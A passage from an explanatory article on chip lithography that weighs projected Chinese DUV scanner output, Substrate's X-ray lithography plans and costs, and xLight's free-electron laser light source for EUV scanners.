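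Patel guesses that China could make around 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030, though he calls this a shot in the dark. If all 100 were immersion machines that worked half as fast as ASML's and could print 7 nm layers, they could expose about 2 million wafers a year, 34 times each. That is slightly more than the podcast host's estimate for existing 7 nm capacity. China would gain a lot, but most of the wafers would come after 2030. Chipmakers elsewhere would benefit only if China bought fewer immersion scanners from ASML, leaving more for them.

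### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace ASML's scanners. Its machine contains a particle accelerator that produces X-rays, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. A shorter wavelength can print finer detail in one exposure, but a given dose then contains fewer photons. Substrate has not disclosed its wavelength. At 4 nanometres, for example, each photon would carry 3.4 times as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose would contain about 30% as many photons. Random variation in the pattern would be almost twice as large unless the machine used a higher dose.

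Substrate published two microscope images when it introduced itself in October 2025. One shows contacts that the company says are 13 nanometres apart. The images are evidence that it can print fine features somewhere on a wafer, but they don't show how many wafers per hour it can expose or how well it can align one layer with the next. ASML's customers were printing with EUV at least six years before they could use it for volume production.

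Substrate also plans to run its own fabs. It has raised $100 million (van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*). By 2017, TRUMPF had spent about two and a half times as much on its EUV laser alone, and SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the cost of an advanced fab at about $15 billion. Substrate's founder, James Proud, has spoken of making the first processors within three years, which SiliconANGLE considers unlikely. The company had no product for sale during its first wave of press coverage (Hutcheson, 2025, *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*).

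Substrate aims to make wafers for closer to $10,000 than $100,000 by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware. The higher figure is a projection of future leading-edge costs. A $10,000 wafer would cost a tenth of that, but about half of the roughly $20,000 TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer today. Substrate has not yet shown a machine comparable to ASML's 2010 pre-production scanner, and it would miss its 2030 target if it took even half as long as ASML did to get from that stage to volume chips.

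### xLight's free-electron laser

xLight, a company in Palo Alto, is developing a new light source for ASML's scanners. It plans to build a large free-electron laser outside the fab and share its light among several scanners, according to Converge Digest. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and emit light, which gathers them into bunches that then emit much more strongly. The wavelength is:

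λ = (magnet period / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here γ is the electrons' energy divided by their rest energy, and K measures how strongly the magnets bend their path. With a magnet period of two centimetres and K equal to 1, producing light of 13.5 nanometres requires a γ of about 1,050, or an energy of 540 million electronvolts. Changing the electrons' energy or the magnets changes the wavelength, so the same technique could later produce shorter wavelengths.

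xLight's laser needs no molten tin, so it would avoid the debris that wears out the collector mirror in today's scanners. Every scanner would still need its stages, frames and Zeiss mirrors, so xLight could make scanners faster but would not increase the number that ASML can build. For the NXE:3800E in the resist example, doubling the light would raise output by 33 percent at a dose of 30 millijoules and 45 percent at 50, if the stages could keep up. One laser feeding ten scanners would then add as much output as three to five extra machines. A breakdown of the laser would stop all ten scanners unless the fab had a second laser or kept the old sources ready.

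The American government has awarded xLight $150 million to build and demonstrate a prototype, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). NIST reports that xLight plans to start using the prototype in Albany, New York, in 2028 and to test it with current EUV scanners. The roadmap in xLight's slides also includes production systems by 2030.

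That leaves xLight about two years to get from first tests to commercial use, which took ASML's own sources about seven. xLight may move faster, because physicists have run free-electron lasers for decades and the scanners already exist. But a fab's light source has to run almost without a break for years, which research lasers don't have to do. By 2030, xLight might supply a few scanners at one or two sites, and ASML plans to be selling its own 1,000-watt source by then.
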